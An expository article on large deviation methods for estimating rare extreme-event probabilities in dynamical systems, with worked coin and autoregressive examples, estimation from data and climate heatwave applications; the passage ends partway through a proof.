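# Large deviation methods for estimating the probability of rare extreme events in dynamical systems

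## What is estimated, and why plain sampling fails

Large deviation theory is the part of probability theory that studies how fast the probability of a rare event shrinks as the event becomes more extreme, and how the event comes about when it does happen. Its first theorem came out of insurance. *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (Cramér, 1938) showed that the chance of many independent claims adding up to far more than their usual total falls exponentially in the number of claims. Engineers, physicists and climate scientists now use the theory to study bridges in earthquakes, rogue waves and heatwaves. These events are damaging but too rare to count in a simulation of practical length.

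### The tail probability, and where the randomness comes from

A dynamical system is a rule that carries a state forward in time: the positions of the parts of a bridge, say, or the winds and temperatures of an atmosphere. An observable is a number computed from that state. Farazmand and Sapsis (2018), in *Extreme Events*, give wave height, temperature and precipitation as examples, and call an event extreme when the observable passes a chosen threshold. With $f$ for the observable and $z$ for the threshold, the quantity to estimate is the tail probability

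$$P(z) = \mathbb{P}(f \ge z).$$

The observable $f$ can be a quantity's value at a single moment, its largest value over an interval, or its average over time. If unusually small values are dangerous, $-f$ replaces $f$.

Equations of motion do not define probabilities by themselves, so something in the problem has to be random, and most of what follows depends on the source of that randomness.

The randomness may be in the system's inputs. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (Dematteis, Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) studies an elastic rod with uncertain stiffness, pulled at one end by a known force. The stiffness is drawn at random once, and the rod then follows a deterministic equation. A random initial state works the same way. So does a random history of ground shaking, which *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) represents as a very long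 random vector, with the uncertain parameters of the structural model appended.

The system may instead receive small random kicks all the time. The standard model is $dx = b(x)\,dt + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,dW$, where $b$ is the deterministic drift, $W$ is Brownian motion (the continuous-time limit of a random walk) and $\varepsilon$ is small. A ball in a valley would stay there forever without noise, but a little noise eventually gets it out, and the tail probability is the probability that this happens within a given time.

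In the remaining case the noise need not be small, and the rarity comes from persistence. One hot day is ordinary, but a forty-day average as high as that day's temperature is rare. *Forecasting Return Time of Extreme Precipitation by Large Deviation Theory* (2026), a study of time averages, takes the averaging time $T$ as the large parameter. This works if the system "mixes", meaning roughly that its correlations with the past decay fast enough for distant stretches of time to be almost independent. If memory is strong, the exponent can scale with some other power of $T$. The system may also have no noise, only chaotic dynamics and a random starting point. *Dynamical phase transition for a logarithm observable in chaotic systems* (2026) contrasts this case, which needs more care, with stochastic processes, where the initial condition has a negligible effect on a long average.

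### What plain Monte Carlo costs

The obvious method is to simulate the system $N$ times and count. Write $X_i = 1$ if run $i$ produces the event and $X_i = 0$ if it does not. Each $X_i$ has mean $P$ and variance $P(1-P)$, so the average of $N$ independent runs has mean $P$ and variance $P(1-P)/N$. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{NP}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{NP}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{1}{P\,\delta^2}.$$

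$NP$ is the expected number of events in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires seeing the event about 100 times, whatever its probability. At $P = 10^{-3}$ this takes $10^5$ runs, which is often feasible. At $P = 10^{-9}$ it takes $10^{11}$ runs, or about 3,000 years on a single processor at one second per run.

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) stresses that too small a sample usually gives an estimate of zero rather than a rough estimate of $P$. If $P = 10^{-9}$, a million runs contain no event 99.9% of the time. A zero estimate still gives some information about $P$. In the Bayesian interpretation that Beck and Zuev describe, if every value of $P$ is equally plausible beforehand, then after $N$ runs without an event, $P$ is below about $3/N$ with 95% probability. For a million runs,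 that bound is three in a million, which is 3,000 times the true value.

Unlike its competitors, plain Monte Carlo has an accuracy that depends only on $N$ and $P$. It does not depend on the number of random inputs or on the shape of the set of inputs that cause the event, which Beck and Zuev note could even be fractal. The methods that need fewer samples all exploit some structure in the problem, so they can fail when that structure is absent. But according to *Safe Start* (2026), which restates the standard theory, good variance reduction in large deviation settings usually reduces the required sample size from order $1/P$ to something that depends only logarithmically on $P$.

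### The large deviation principle

Suppose a parameter $n$ measures how far the problem is from ordinary randomness: the number of claims, the averaging time, or one over the noise strength. Informally, a large deviation principle is the statement that

$$P_n(A) \approx e^{-n \min_{x \in A} I(x)}$$

for an event $A$, with a function $I \ge 0$ that does not depend on $n$. This $I$ is the rate function. It is zero at the typical outcome and positive elsewhere, and its smallest value over the event sets the exponent.

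The exact definition, as Varadhan (2008), in *Large deviations*, states it, replaces the vague "$\approx$" with two inequalities. Let $a_n$ be a sequence that grows to infinity, the speed, which is often just $n$. The probabilities $P_n$ satisfy a large deviation principle with rate function $I$ and speed $a_n$ if

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{a_n}\log P_n(C) \le -\inf_{x\in C} I(x) \quad\text{for every closed set } C,$$

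$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{a_n}\log P_n(U) \ge -\inf_{x\in U} I(x) \quad\text{for every open set } U.$$

A closed set includes its boundary and an open set excludes it. Varadhan also requires the set $\{x : I(x) \le \ell\}$ to be compact for every finite $\ell$, which guarantees that $I$ attains its minimum on any closed event where it is finite for at least one outcome.

Two inequalities are needed because a single equation would not hold for all sets. A continuous random variable takes any single value with probability zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity, while the rate function at that value may be finite. The upper bound still holds, since a single point is a closed set, and the lower bound places no constraint on this case. If the rate function is continuous, the two bounds usually coincide for an event such as "the observable is at least $z$", so the limit exists.

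The large deviation principle guarantees only that the logarithm of the true probability, divided by the logarithm of the estimate, tends to 1. The probabilities themselves can differ by any factor that grows or shrinks more slowly than an exponential in the speed. People who use these estimates easily forget this, and the coin example below quantifies the difference.

Dematteis and colleagues use a slightly unusual version. They leave the distribution of the random inputs unchanged and let the threshold $z$ grow. Under suitable assumptions, $P(z)$ then behaves like $e^{-I(\theta^*(z))}$, where $\theta^*(z)$ is the input that minimises $I$ among those that reach the threshold. The speed doesn't have to be known beforehand, because the minimisation determines it.

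### Why the cheapest route dominates

If an event can happen in several ways, with probabilities $e^{-nI_1}$, $e^{-nI_2}$ and so on, its total probability is the sum of these terms. For large $n$ the term with the smallest $I$ dominates the sum, which is why the exponent contains a minimum. For example, with two ways, $I_1 = 0.02$ and $I_2 = 0.03$, the probabilities at $n = 1{,}000$ are $e^{-20}$ and $e^{-30}$. The first is about 22,000 times the second, so when the event happens, it almost certainly happens the first way.

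This is why a large deviation is said to occur in the least unlikely of all the unlikely ways. Galfi, Lucarini and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to heatwaves in *Applications of large deviation theory in geophysical fluid dynamics and climate science*. Many atmospheric patterns could make one location very hot. If a large deviation law holds there, nearly all the most extreme heatwaves come with one large-scale pattern, which is very rare in the ordinary weather record but typical among heatwaves of that severity. They cite the 2010 Russian heatwave as typical in this sense.

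This result holds in the limit of large $n$. At finite $n$, two routes with nearly equal probabilities can both matter, and many slightly less likely routes can together outweigh the most likely one. The type of route also depends on the tails of the random variables. In sums with light tails, many terms each deviate a little, which *Clustering of large deviations in heavy-tailed moving averages* (2026) calls a "conspiracy". With heavy tails, one or a few exceptional values account for nearly all of the deviation, and the exponential estimates no longer apply.

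### At least 600 heads in 1,000 tosses

A fair coin shows the whole procedure with an exact answer to check against. The probability of exactly $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is $\binom{n}{k}2^{-n}$. Varadhan replaces the factorials by Stirling's approximation, sets $k = ns$, and finds that the logarithm is $-nI(s)$ plus terms that grow more slowly than $n$, with

$$I(s) = \log 2 + s\log s + (1-s)\log(1-s).$$

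The rate function $I(s)$ is zero at $s = 1/2$ and increases towards $s = 1$, so the most likely outcome with at least 60% heads is exactly 60%, where $I(0.6) = 0.0201$. For 1,000 tosses, this gives an estimated probability of $e^{-20.1}$, or about $2\times10^{-9}$. The exact probability is about $1.4\times10^{-10}$.

So the estimate is 13 times too high. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the use. One line of arithmetic places the probability around one in a billion, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need roughly $7\times10^{11}$ repetitions of the 1,000 tosses for 10% accuracy. The method also correctly identifies how the event happens. Given at least 600 heads, the count is exactly 600 about a third of the time and at most 610 about 99% of the time, and the heads are spread through the sequence as if the coin landed heads 60% of the time. The estimate omits the prefactor, the factor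 in front of the exponential, which is about 0.08 here.

More tosses do not cure this, at least not in the way one might hope:

| Tosses | Exact probability of at least 60% heads | Estimate $e^{-nI(0.6)}$ | Estimate divided by exact | Minus log of exact, per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.13 | 4.7 | 0.0356 |
| 1,000 | $1.4\times10^{-10}$ | $1.8\times10^{-9}$ | 13 | 0.0227 |
| 10,000 | $8.7\times10^{-90}$ | $3.6\times10^{-88}$ | 41 | 0.0205 |

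The last column approaches 0.0201, as the theorem predicts, while the ratio of the probabilities gets worse. The same growth in $n$ is a much bigger problem for plain Monte Carlo. Touchette (2011) points out in *A basic introduction to large deviations* that it needs more than about $e^{nI}$ samples to see the event even once, so doubling the number of tosses roughly squares the number of samples required.

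### Two neighbouring theories

The central limit theorem describes how likely a sum of $n$ independent terms is to deviate from its mean by a fixed number $x$ of standard deviations as $n$ grows. It does not settle the 60% question because that deviation is proportional to $n$, so $x$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$. Cramér found that the ratio of the true tail to the normal one involves an exponential correction factor, whose exponent is $x^3/\sqrt{n}$ times a power series in $x/\sqrt{n}$. This factor is generally negligible only while $x$ is small compared with $n^{1/6}$, which is about 3 for a thousand terms. His result requires the average of $e^{hX}$ to be finite for small $h$ of either sign, which is not true of heavy-tailed distributions.

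Touchette describes the relation in terms of the rate function. Near the typical value, $I$ is approximately a parabola, which gives the normal approximation. For the coin the parabola is $2(s-\tfrac12)^2$. At 60% heads it gives 0.0200, against the true 0.0201. The normal tail for 600 heads, $1.3\times10^{-10}$, is much closer to the exact value than the bare large deviation estimate $e^{-nI}$, because the normal formula includes a prefactor and a fair coin has no skewness. At 800 heads the parabola gives 0.180 against 0.193, and this small difference becomes large when multiplied by 1,000 and exponentiated. The normal tail is then about 170,000 times too large, while $e^{-nI}$ is off by a factor of 24.

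Extreme value theory starts from data instead of a model. It studies the maximum of many random variables, and its central theorem says that for independent draws from one distribution, the suitably rescaled maximum can converge to only three families of distributions. As Farazmand and Sapsis note, this allows statements about extremes that nobody has yet observed. The method is to fit one of the families to the largest values on record and extrapolate. According to Galfi and colleagues, extreme value theory is used to predict events larger than those in the record, while large deviation theory is used to predict events that are larger, more persistent, or both. The fit needs no equations of motion, which is useful when none are available, but by itself it does not show how the event comes about, and the extrapolation depends on the assumption that the tail continues in the fitted shape.

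### Which procedure for which randomness

| What is random | What becomes large | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, parameters or initial state | The threshold $z$ | The input with the lowest rate function among those that reach the threshold |
| Small noise throughout the motion | One over the noise strength, $1/\varepsilon$ | The path of lowest cost that reaches the threshold |
| A long time average | The averaging time $T$ | The growth rate of an exponential average, which the Gärtner–Ellis theorem turns into a rate function |

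Plain Monte Carlo is a better choice than large deviation methods if runs take little compute and the event occurs about once every few thousand runs. If there is a long record but no trustworthy model, extreme value theory is the natural starting point.

Some problems fall under two rows, such as a long-time average in a system with weak noise, and the order of the limits then matters. Touchette requires taking the long-time limit before the low-noise limit, because a system without noise is no longer random and so has no large deviation principle in time.

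## Computing a rate function with the Gärtner–Ellis theorem

The rate function for the coin was easy to compute because the exact distribution of the number of heads has a formula. There is rarely a formula for the distribution of a long average over a dynamical system, but we can often compute an average of exponentials instead, and under fairly mild conditions that is enough to find the rate function. Let $A_n$ be the average of an observable over $n$ steps, so that $nA_n$ is the sum. The procedure has three steps.

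1. Compute the scaled cumulant generating function

$$\lambda(k) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{nkA_n}\big].$$

2. Check that $\lambda$ meets the conditions of the Gärtner–Ellis theorem.

3. Take the Legendre transform

$$I(x) = \sup_k\,\{kx - \lambda(k)\}.$$

At $k=0$ all outcomes count equally in the expectation, and as $k$ grows, outcomes with large sums count more. When $\lambda$ is smooth, the maximizing $k$ for a given $x$ solves $\lambda'(k)=x$, so the slope of $\lambda$ at $k$ is the value of the average that corresponds to that $k$.

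### Independent terms: Cramér's theorem

If the terms are independent copies of a variable $X$, the expectation of $e^{k(X_1+\dots+X_n)}$ is a product of $n$ equal factors. No limit is then necessary, and $\lambda(k)=\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{kX}]$ for every $n$. Cramér's theorem, in its modern form, says that if this function is finite for $k$ near zero, then for every $x$ above the mean

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\ln\mathbb{P}(A_n\ge x) = -I(x).$$

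Three cases that Touchette works out cover a good deal of practice:

| Distribution of each term | $\lambda(k)$ | $I(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ | $\mu k+\sigma^2k^2/2$ | $(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ |
| Exponential, mean $\mu$ | $-\ln(1-\mu k)$ for $k<1/\mu$ | $x/\mu-1-\ln(x/\mu)$ |
| 1 with probability $\alpha$, otherwise 0 | $\ln(\alpha e^k+1-\alpha)$ | $x\ln\frac{x}{\alpha}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-\alpha}$ |

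Setting $\alpha=1/2$ in the last row gives back the coin.

Gaussianity makes the rate function quadratic but is not a condition of the theorem. For 800 heads, the parabola of the normal approximation was too low. For exponential terms with mean and variance 1, the parabola is $(x-1)^2/2$. It is too high above the mean, giving 0.5 at $x=2$ where the true rate is 0.307, and too low below the mean, giving 0.125 at $x=0.5$ where the true rate is 0.193.

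### Dependent terms

The definition of $\lambda$ makes sense whether or not the terms are independent. The hard part is to show that its transform still governs the tail. Jürgen Gärtner proved this in 1977 for the case where $\lambda$ is finite for all $k$ and differentiable. Richard Ellis extended the result in 1984 to functions that become infinite for some $k$, as happens with exponential tails. The conditions are:

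1. The limit $\lambda(k)$ exists for every real $k$, possibly as $+\infty$.
2. It is finite on an open interval around $k=0$.
3. It is differentiable everywhere inside the set where it is finite.
4. It is steep: if that set has an edge, $|\lambda'(k)|$ grows without bound as $k$ approaches the edge from inside.

The function $\lambda$ must also be lower semicontinuous, a technical requirement which here means that it may not jump at an edge to a finite value above the one it was approaching. Under these conditions $A_n$ satisfies a large deviation principle with speed $n$, and the rate function is the Legendre transform of $\lambda$. If the natural speed is another sequence $a_n$, it replaces $n$ throughout. Touchette's shorter version requires only differentiability, which suffices when $\lambda$ is finite everywhere.

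Heavy tails violate the condition that $\lambda(k)$ be finite near $k=0$. The Landau distribution, which *Forecasting Return Time of Extreme Precipitation by Large Deviation Theory* fits to heavy rainfall, has infinite $\lambda(k)$ for every positive $k$ unless it is truncated. Long memory can violate the same condition even when each value is Gaussian. If correlations decay so slowly that their sum diverges, $n$ times the variance of $A_n$ grows without limit, and so does the quantity whose limit would define $\lambda(k)$.

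### Why the theorem holds

The upper bound takes one line. For $k>0$, the quantity $e^{nk(A_n-x)}$ is at least 1 whenever $A_n\ge x$, and it is positive otherwise, so its mean is at least the probability of the event:

$$\mathbb{P}(A_n\ge x)\le e^{-nkx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{nkA_n}\big]\approx e^{-n(kx-\lambda(k))}.$$

The upper bound comes from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential. Every positive $k$ gives a valid bound, and the smallest is $e^{-nI(x)}$. For independent terms the bound holds at every $n$, not only in the limit, which is why all the estimates for the coin were too high.

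The lower bound needs exponential tilting. Multiply the probability of each outcome by $e^{nkA_n}$ and rescale so that the total is 1. Under this tilted distribution the scaled cumulant generating function at $h$ is $\lambda(k+h)-\lambda(k)$, whose slope at $h=0$ is $\lambda'(k)$, so the average now settles at $\lambda'(k)$. Choose $k$ so that this value lies just above $x$. The event that was rare is now nearly certain. To return to the original probability, undo the reweighting, which for outcomes close to $x$ costs a factor of about $e^{-n(kx-\lambda(k))}$. That matches the upper bound. (The same trick makes a sampling method, since it produces the rare event on demand.)

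This argument depends on the last two conditions. If $\lambda$ has a kink at $k$, it has no single slope there, and the tilted average need not converge to a single value. If $\lambda$ is not steep, its slope has an upper limit, and no tilt can make an average above that limit typical.

For an example of the second problem, take the average of $n$ independent standard normal variables and add $Y/n$, where $Y$ is an independent exponential variable with mean 1, which could represent an initial disturbance that never decays. Then $\lambda(k)=k^2/2$ for $k<1$ and is infinite for $k\ge 1$, so its slope never exceeds 1. The most likely way to reach a value of 0.9 is through the normal variables alone, but at 1.5 they average about 1 and $Y$ supplies the remaining $0.5n$. For $x>1$ the true rate is $x-\tfrac12$, which the Legendre transform also gives. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but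 not necessary, so the transform can still be correct when one of them fails, but it needs a separate justification.

### A process with memory

Let each value be 0.8 times the last plus a fresh Gaussian kick of variance 1:

$$X_{t} = 0.8\,X_{t-1}+\xi_t.$$

How likely is it that the average over 1,000 steps is at least 1? Adding up the equation over $n$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^n X_t = 5\sum_{t=1}^n \xi_t + 4\,(X_0-X_n).$$

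The last term does not grow with $n$. To leading order the sum is therefore five times the sum of independent kicks, with variance $25n$, and

$$\lambda(k)=\tfrac{25}{2}k^2,\qquad I(x)=\frac{x^2}{50}=0.02\,x^2.$$

This $\lambda$ is finite and differentiable for every $k$, so all the conditions hold. At $x=1$, the maximum over $k$ is at $k=0.04$, which gives a rate function of 0.02 and an exponent of $1{,}000\times0.02=20$.

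A more general method applies to Markov chains, processes whose next state depends only on the present one. For a chain with finitely many states, Touchette multiplies each transition probability $\pi(x'|x)$ by $e^{kx'}$, finds the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, and takes its logarithm. If the finite chain is ergodic (it eventually visits all its states, whatever the start), this logarithm is always differentiable. With infinitely many states, the logarithm may not be differentiable or may not exist. The process above has a continuum of states, but the method still works there. Applying the tilted transition to the function $e^{4kx}$ multiplies it by $e^{25k^2/2}$, whose logarithm is the same $\lambda$ as before.

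Because the process is Gaussian, the estimate can be checked against the exact probability. When the process starts from its long-run distribution, its 1,000-step average has standard deviation 0.158. The threshold is 6.34 standard deviations from the mean, so the exact probability is $1.2\times10^{-10}$. The estimate $e^{-20}$ is $2.1\times10^{-9}$, about 18 times too high, because it leaves out the prefactor.

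Suppose we instead treat the values as independent and apply Cramér's theorem using their variance, $1/(1-0.8^2)=2.78$. The rate becomes $x^2/(2\times2.78)=0.18x^2$, the exponent is 180, and the estimated probability is around $10^{-78}$. This estimate is too small by nearly 70 orders of magnitude, even though the calculation uses the right distribution for the individual values.

The difference is in how the event happens. With memory, the kicks need to average only 0.2, because the process keeps 80% of what it already has and then hovers around 1. A shift of 0.2 in a unit Gaussian kick costs $0.2^2/2=0.02$ per step. Without memory, each value has to be pushed the whole way to 1 afresh, at a cost of 0.18. The ratio of the two costs is 9, which is also the integrated autocorrelation time

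$$\tau = 1+2\sum_{j\ge1}0.8^j = 9.$$

For the purposes of the average, then, 1,000 steps are worth about 111 independent ones.

The same method works when the kicks are not Gaussian. If they are fair coin flips worth $+1$ or $-1$, which also have variance 1, then $\lambda(k)=\ln\cosh 5k$. An average of 1 requires kicks that average 0.2, which means 60% heads, so the rate is 0.0201, the same as in the coin example. The rates for the two kinds of kicks differ more at larger averages. At $x=4$ the rate is 0.368 with coin flips and 0.32 with Gaussian kicks, and a long-run average above 5 is impossible with coin flips.

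### When the limit has a kink

Draw a sign once, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and then average $n$ independent Gaussian values of variance 1 centred on that sign. The result is a mixture of two populations, and

$$\lambda(k)=\frac{k^2}{2}+|k|.$$

At $k=0$ the slope jumps from $-1$ to $1$. The true rate function is the smaller of $(x-1)^2/2$ and $(x+1)^2/2$, which is zero at both centres and rises to $1/2$ between them. The Legendre transform, however, is zero everywhere from $-1$ to $1$. For $n=100$, averages near zero have a probability of order $e^{-50}$, but the transform implies no exponential decay.

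A Legendre transform is always convex, so it cannot reproduce a hump and instead returns the convex hull, the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds the true rate function. Tilting fails for the same reason. A slightly positive $k$ selects the population at $+1$, a slightly negative $k$ selects the one at $-1$, and no $k$ makes an average of zero typical.

For a tail probability the loss is harmless in this example, since half of all averages lie near $+1$. It matters when the second population is exponentially rare. Suppose the values are centred on 0, except that with probability $e^{-n}$ they are all centred on 2. The true rate for an average of at least 1.2 is 0.72, whereas the transform gives 0.475. With $n=20$ the exponents are 14.4 and 9.5, and the transform overstates the probability by a factor of more than 100. The error can only be an overestimate, because the exponential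 Markov inequality gives a valid upper bound even when $\lambda$ has a kink.

A system that can switch between its phases behaves differently from one that is stuck in whichever it started in. Take a chain with values $+1$ and $-1$ that switches with probability $q=0.001$ at each step. The eigenvalue recipe gives

$$\lambda(k)=\ln\Big[(1-q)\cosh k+\sqrt{(1-q)^2\sinh^2k+q^2}\Big],$$

which is smooth, although only just: its slope goes from about $-0.95$ to $0.95$ as $k$ moves from $-0.003$ to $0.003$. The rate between $-1$ and $1$ never exceeds about 0.001. Here the almost flat rate function is correct, since an average of zero only requires the system to spend half its time in each state. But this holds for averages over many thousands of steps. Over 100 steps the chain stays in its starting state nine times out of ten, and its averages look like those of the permanent mixture. So when a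 numerical $\lambda$ shows something like a kink, it helps to know how long the system takes to switch compared with the averaging time.

### Estimating the generating function from data

If there is no formula for $\lambda$, one can average the exponentials over a sample. With $M$ independent observations $X^{(1)},\dots,X^{(M)}$, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda_M(k)=\ln\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M e^{kX^{(j)}}\Big),$$

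and its Legendre transform estimates the rate function. *Estimating large deviation rate functions* (2015) proves that both converge in probability to the true functions as the sample grows. The catch is that the sample size needed depends on $k$, and the values of $k$ that describe rare events are the expensive ones.

Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) show in *Convergence of large deviation estimators* that at large $k$ the term with the largest observation, $X_{\max}$, outweighs all the others together. The estimate then becomes a straight line with slope $X_{\max}$. If the observable is bounded and the sample covers its range, the true $\lambda$ also straightens out, so the estimate remains accurate. In their test with values of 0 and 1, a sample of 20 came close to the true function. For an unbounded observable, the straight line is an artefact whose slope changes from one sample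 to the next.

The true average of $e^{kX}$ comes mostly from values of $X$ near the point that is typical under the tilt, which for a standard Gaussian is $k$ itself. If the sample contains no values that far out, the estimate misses the main contribution. Rohwer and colleagues write $k_c$ for the largest usable $k$. For Gaussian data, $k_c$ grows only like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of observations, so going from a thousand observations to a million extends the usable range by a factor of about 1.4. For exponential data with mean $\mu$, it stays at $1/\mu$ regardless of sample size. For a power-law tail it is zero, even though the formula still returns a number for every $k$.

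The ordinary standard error becomes unreliable at even smaller $k$, above $k_c/2$, because the variance of $e^{kX}$ involves the average of $e^{2kX}$. Between $k_c/2$ and $k_c$, Rohwer and colleagues recommend measuring the spread over repeated samples, or over bootstrap samples redrawn from the data. They find no useful information beyond $k_c$. Analysts usually don't know the tail that determines $k_c$, so a practical cut-off helps. *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models* (2019) discards every $k$ at which the largest observation supplies more than half of the sum, a limit it describes as arbitrary.

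Correlated data need an extra step, which Rohwer and colleagues describe as block averaging. It cuts the record into blocks of length $b$, treats the block sums as independent observations, and divides the resulting logarithm by $b$. The blocks must be longer than the correlation time, so in practice one lengthens them until the estimate stops changing. But longer blocks are fewer, and each must deviate by more standard deviations to reach a given average. To see this trade-off, suppose we have a million steps of the process with memory and again want the probability that a 1,000-step average reaches 1.

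| Block length | Blocks in the record | Exponent, with no sampling error | Standard deviations from the mean at which a block averages 1 | Standard deviations that one block in the record should exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 180 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 25.6 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Using blocks of one step again wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. Blocks of 20 steps, about twice the correlation time, are still too short and give an error of 5.6 in the exponent, or a factor of nearly 300 in the probability. Blocks of 1,000 steps have almost no bias, but none in the record comes near the values that matter. Blocks of 100 steps work, with a sampling error of about 0.8 in the exponent, or a factor of a little over 2 in the probability. Counting events directly would not have worked, since the expected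 number of events among the record's 1,000 separate stretches of 1,000 steps is about $10^{-7}$.

That gain depends on treating a 1,000-step deviation as ten consecutive 100-step deviations, each of a size the record contains. If the system has a slower mechanism that acts only over 1,000 steps, 100-step blocks will not reveal it.

### Heatwaves and cold spells

Climate scientists have estimated rate functions for long spells of heat and cold. Gálfi, Lucarini and Wouters (2018), in *A Large Deviation Theory-based Analysis of Heat Waves and Cold Spells*, began with a simplified atmosphere that has no mountains, moisture or seasons, and simulated it for 10,000 years. They estimated rate functions directly from histograms of block averages, rescaled by the integrated autocorrelation time. The estimates stopped changing at blocks of about 20 correlation times, which at 60° latitude is 26 days.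 (In the process with memory, 20 correlation times would be 180 steps, and the exponent would come out at 20.5.)

The run was long enough for a proper test. Predictions from the 26-day averages of how often 40-day and 53-day averages would exceed given temperatures agreed well with the counts in the simulation. Extreme value fits agreed too, but each averaging length needed its own fit, with fewer data as the length increased. In a second test on 100-year pieces of the run, which are closer to the length of a real record, the large deviation estimates remained reasonable for events that recur every few decades to every few centuries, though they slightly overestimated the temperatures. Extreme value fits were a little closer on average but varied more from piece to piece.

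Galfi and Lucarini (2020), in *Fingerprinting Heatwaves and Cold Spells and Assessing Their Response to Climate Change*, moved to a full Earth system model with realistic geography. They used a 1,000-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate and a 140-year simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide, which is about 6 K warmer. They analysed surface temperature in nine regions of the northern hemisphere, separately for extended summers of 160 days and extended winters of 105 days. Over land and the Mediterranean, the rate functions converged for averages over one to two months, about the length of the most damaging heatwaves and cold spells.

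In the warmer climate, the summer rate functions were flatter over the Mediterranean and all the land regions. A flatter rate function means that long departures from the mean are more likely, and the mean itself also rose. In winter, the rate functions of the northern regions became steeper. This change and the higher mean both made long cold spells rarer.

They found no large deviation principle for the North Atlantic or the North Pacific in either season. They attribute this to the ocean's long memory, and Galfi and colleagues add in their 2021 review that correlations there decay more slowly than exponentially over a wide range of time scales. However, the test could not distinguish a rate function that does not exist from one that needs a year of averaging to converge, because a block cannot be longer than the season.

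All the rate functions that did converge were close to parabolas, which gives a simple rule for the probability that an $n$-day average departs from its mean by $a$:

$$\ln p \approx -\frac{n\,a^2}{2\tau\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of daily temperature and $\tau$ the integrated autocorrelation time in days. It is the formula of the process with memory, where $2\tau\sigma^2=2\times9\times2.78=50$. According to this rule, doubling the length of a heatwave squares its probability, and doubling its intensity raises the probability to the fourth power, prefactors aside. Galfi and Lucarini tried the rule at two places hit by extremes in 2010, one west of Moscow and one in western Siberia. Starting from the return times of mild 30-day anomalies of 1 °C and −2 °C, they report accurate predictions for much larger anomalies over 30 and 60 days, and they call this a first attempt.

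The central limit theorem would also give a parabola once the variance is corrected for correlation. In these regions, large deviation theory was therefore useful mostly for establishing how far from the mean the Gaussian formula can be trusted and how long the averages must be. It would be more useful where the rate function departs from the parabola, but at those values of $k$ a few observations dominate the estimate.

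They used the same simulation to check the claim that a severe heatwave has one typical cause. They took the 20 spells in the pre-industrial run in which the temperature west of Moscow averaged at least 4.5 K above normal over 30 days, as it did in the Russian heatwave of 2010, and averaged their weather maps into a composite. The temperature anomalies observed in August 2010 had a correlation of 0.54 with this composite, near the lower end of the 0.47 to 0.87 range for the 20 simulated heatwaves. For the pressure pattern higher up, the observed correlation was 0.29, at the bottom of the simulated range. The Siberian cold spell of January 2010 fitted better, with correlations of 0.80 for temperature and 0.64 for pressure.

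## Finding the most likely cause when inputs are random and the equations known

If the equations are known and only the inputs are random, an optimiser can find the most likely cause of an extreme event without any examples of it, and the same calculation gives the exponent of the event's probability. Galfi and Lucarini, by contrast, needed 20 examples from a 1,000-year simulation to identify the typical weather of a severe Russian heatwave. Dematteis and colleagues set out the optimisation method in their study of the elastic rod, together with a theorem on when it works.

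Put all the random inputs (parameters, initial state, or both) into a vector $\theta$. The equations turn $\theta$ into a state $u(T)$ at time $T$, and the observable turns that state into a number, $F(\theta)=f(u(T))$. The estimate is

$$P(z)=\mathbb{P}\big(F(\theta)\ge z\big)\approx \exp\Big(-\min_{F(\theta)\ge z} I(\theta)\Big),$$

with "$\approx$" in the same logarithmic sense as before, now as $z$ grows. The rate function comes from the same transform as in the last section, with a vector $\eta$ in place of the single slope $k$:

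$$I(\theta)=\max_\eta\{\eta\cdot\theta-S(\eta)\},\qquad S(\eta)=\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta\cdot\theta}\big].$$

For independent standard normal inputs, $I(\theta)=|\theta|^2/2$, so the most likely cause is the input closest to the origin among all those that reach the threshold.

Fixing $\theta$ determines the whole trajectory, so the search is over a list of numbers. *Numerical computation of rare events via large deviation theory* (Grafke and Vanden-Eijnden, 2018) reviews this search and the one for systems with continuing noise, where the unknown is an entire path.

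### Five assumptions, and where the proof uses them

The proof relies on exponential tilting, like that of the Gärtner–Ellis theorem. The first three assumptions make the tilt possible.

1. $F$ varies smoothly with the inputs, and the length of its gradient stays above some positive constant. The set of inputs that cause the event then has a smooth boundary, with a definite perpendicular direction at each point.
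2. $S(\eta)$ is finite and differentiable for every $\eta$. This means that every tilted distribution exists and has mean $\nabla S(\eta)$.
3. Above some threshold, the minimiser $\theta^*(z)$ moves smoothly as $z$ rises, its rate $I(\theta^*(z))$ rises steadily to infinity, and the gradient of $I$ at that point stays away from zero. So the event keeps getting rarer, and its least unlikely point lies on the boundary of the event region.

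Now take the tilt $\eta^*=\nabla I(\theta^*)$, which moves the mean of the inputs exactly to $\theta^*$, at the edge of the event. Undoing the tilt gives an identity with no approximation in it:

$$P(z)=e^{-I(\theta^*)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\eta^*}\Big[e^{-\eta^*\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)}\,\mathbf 1\{F(\theta)\ge z\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\eta^*}$ is an average over the tilted inputs, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The exponent is correct if the logarithm of this average is small compared with $I(\theta^*)$. The remaining two assumptions bound the average from above and below.

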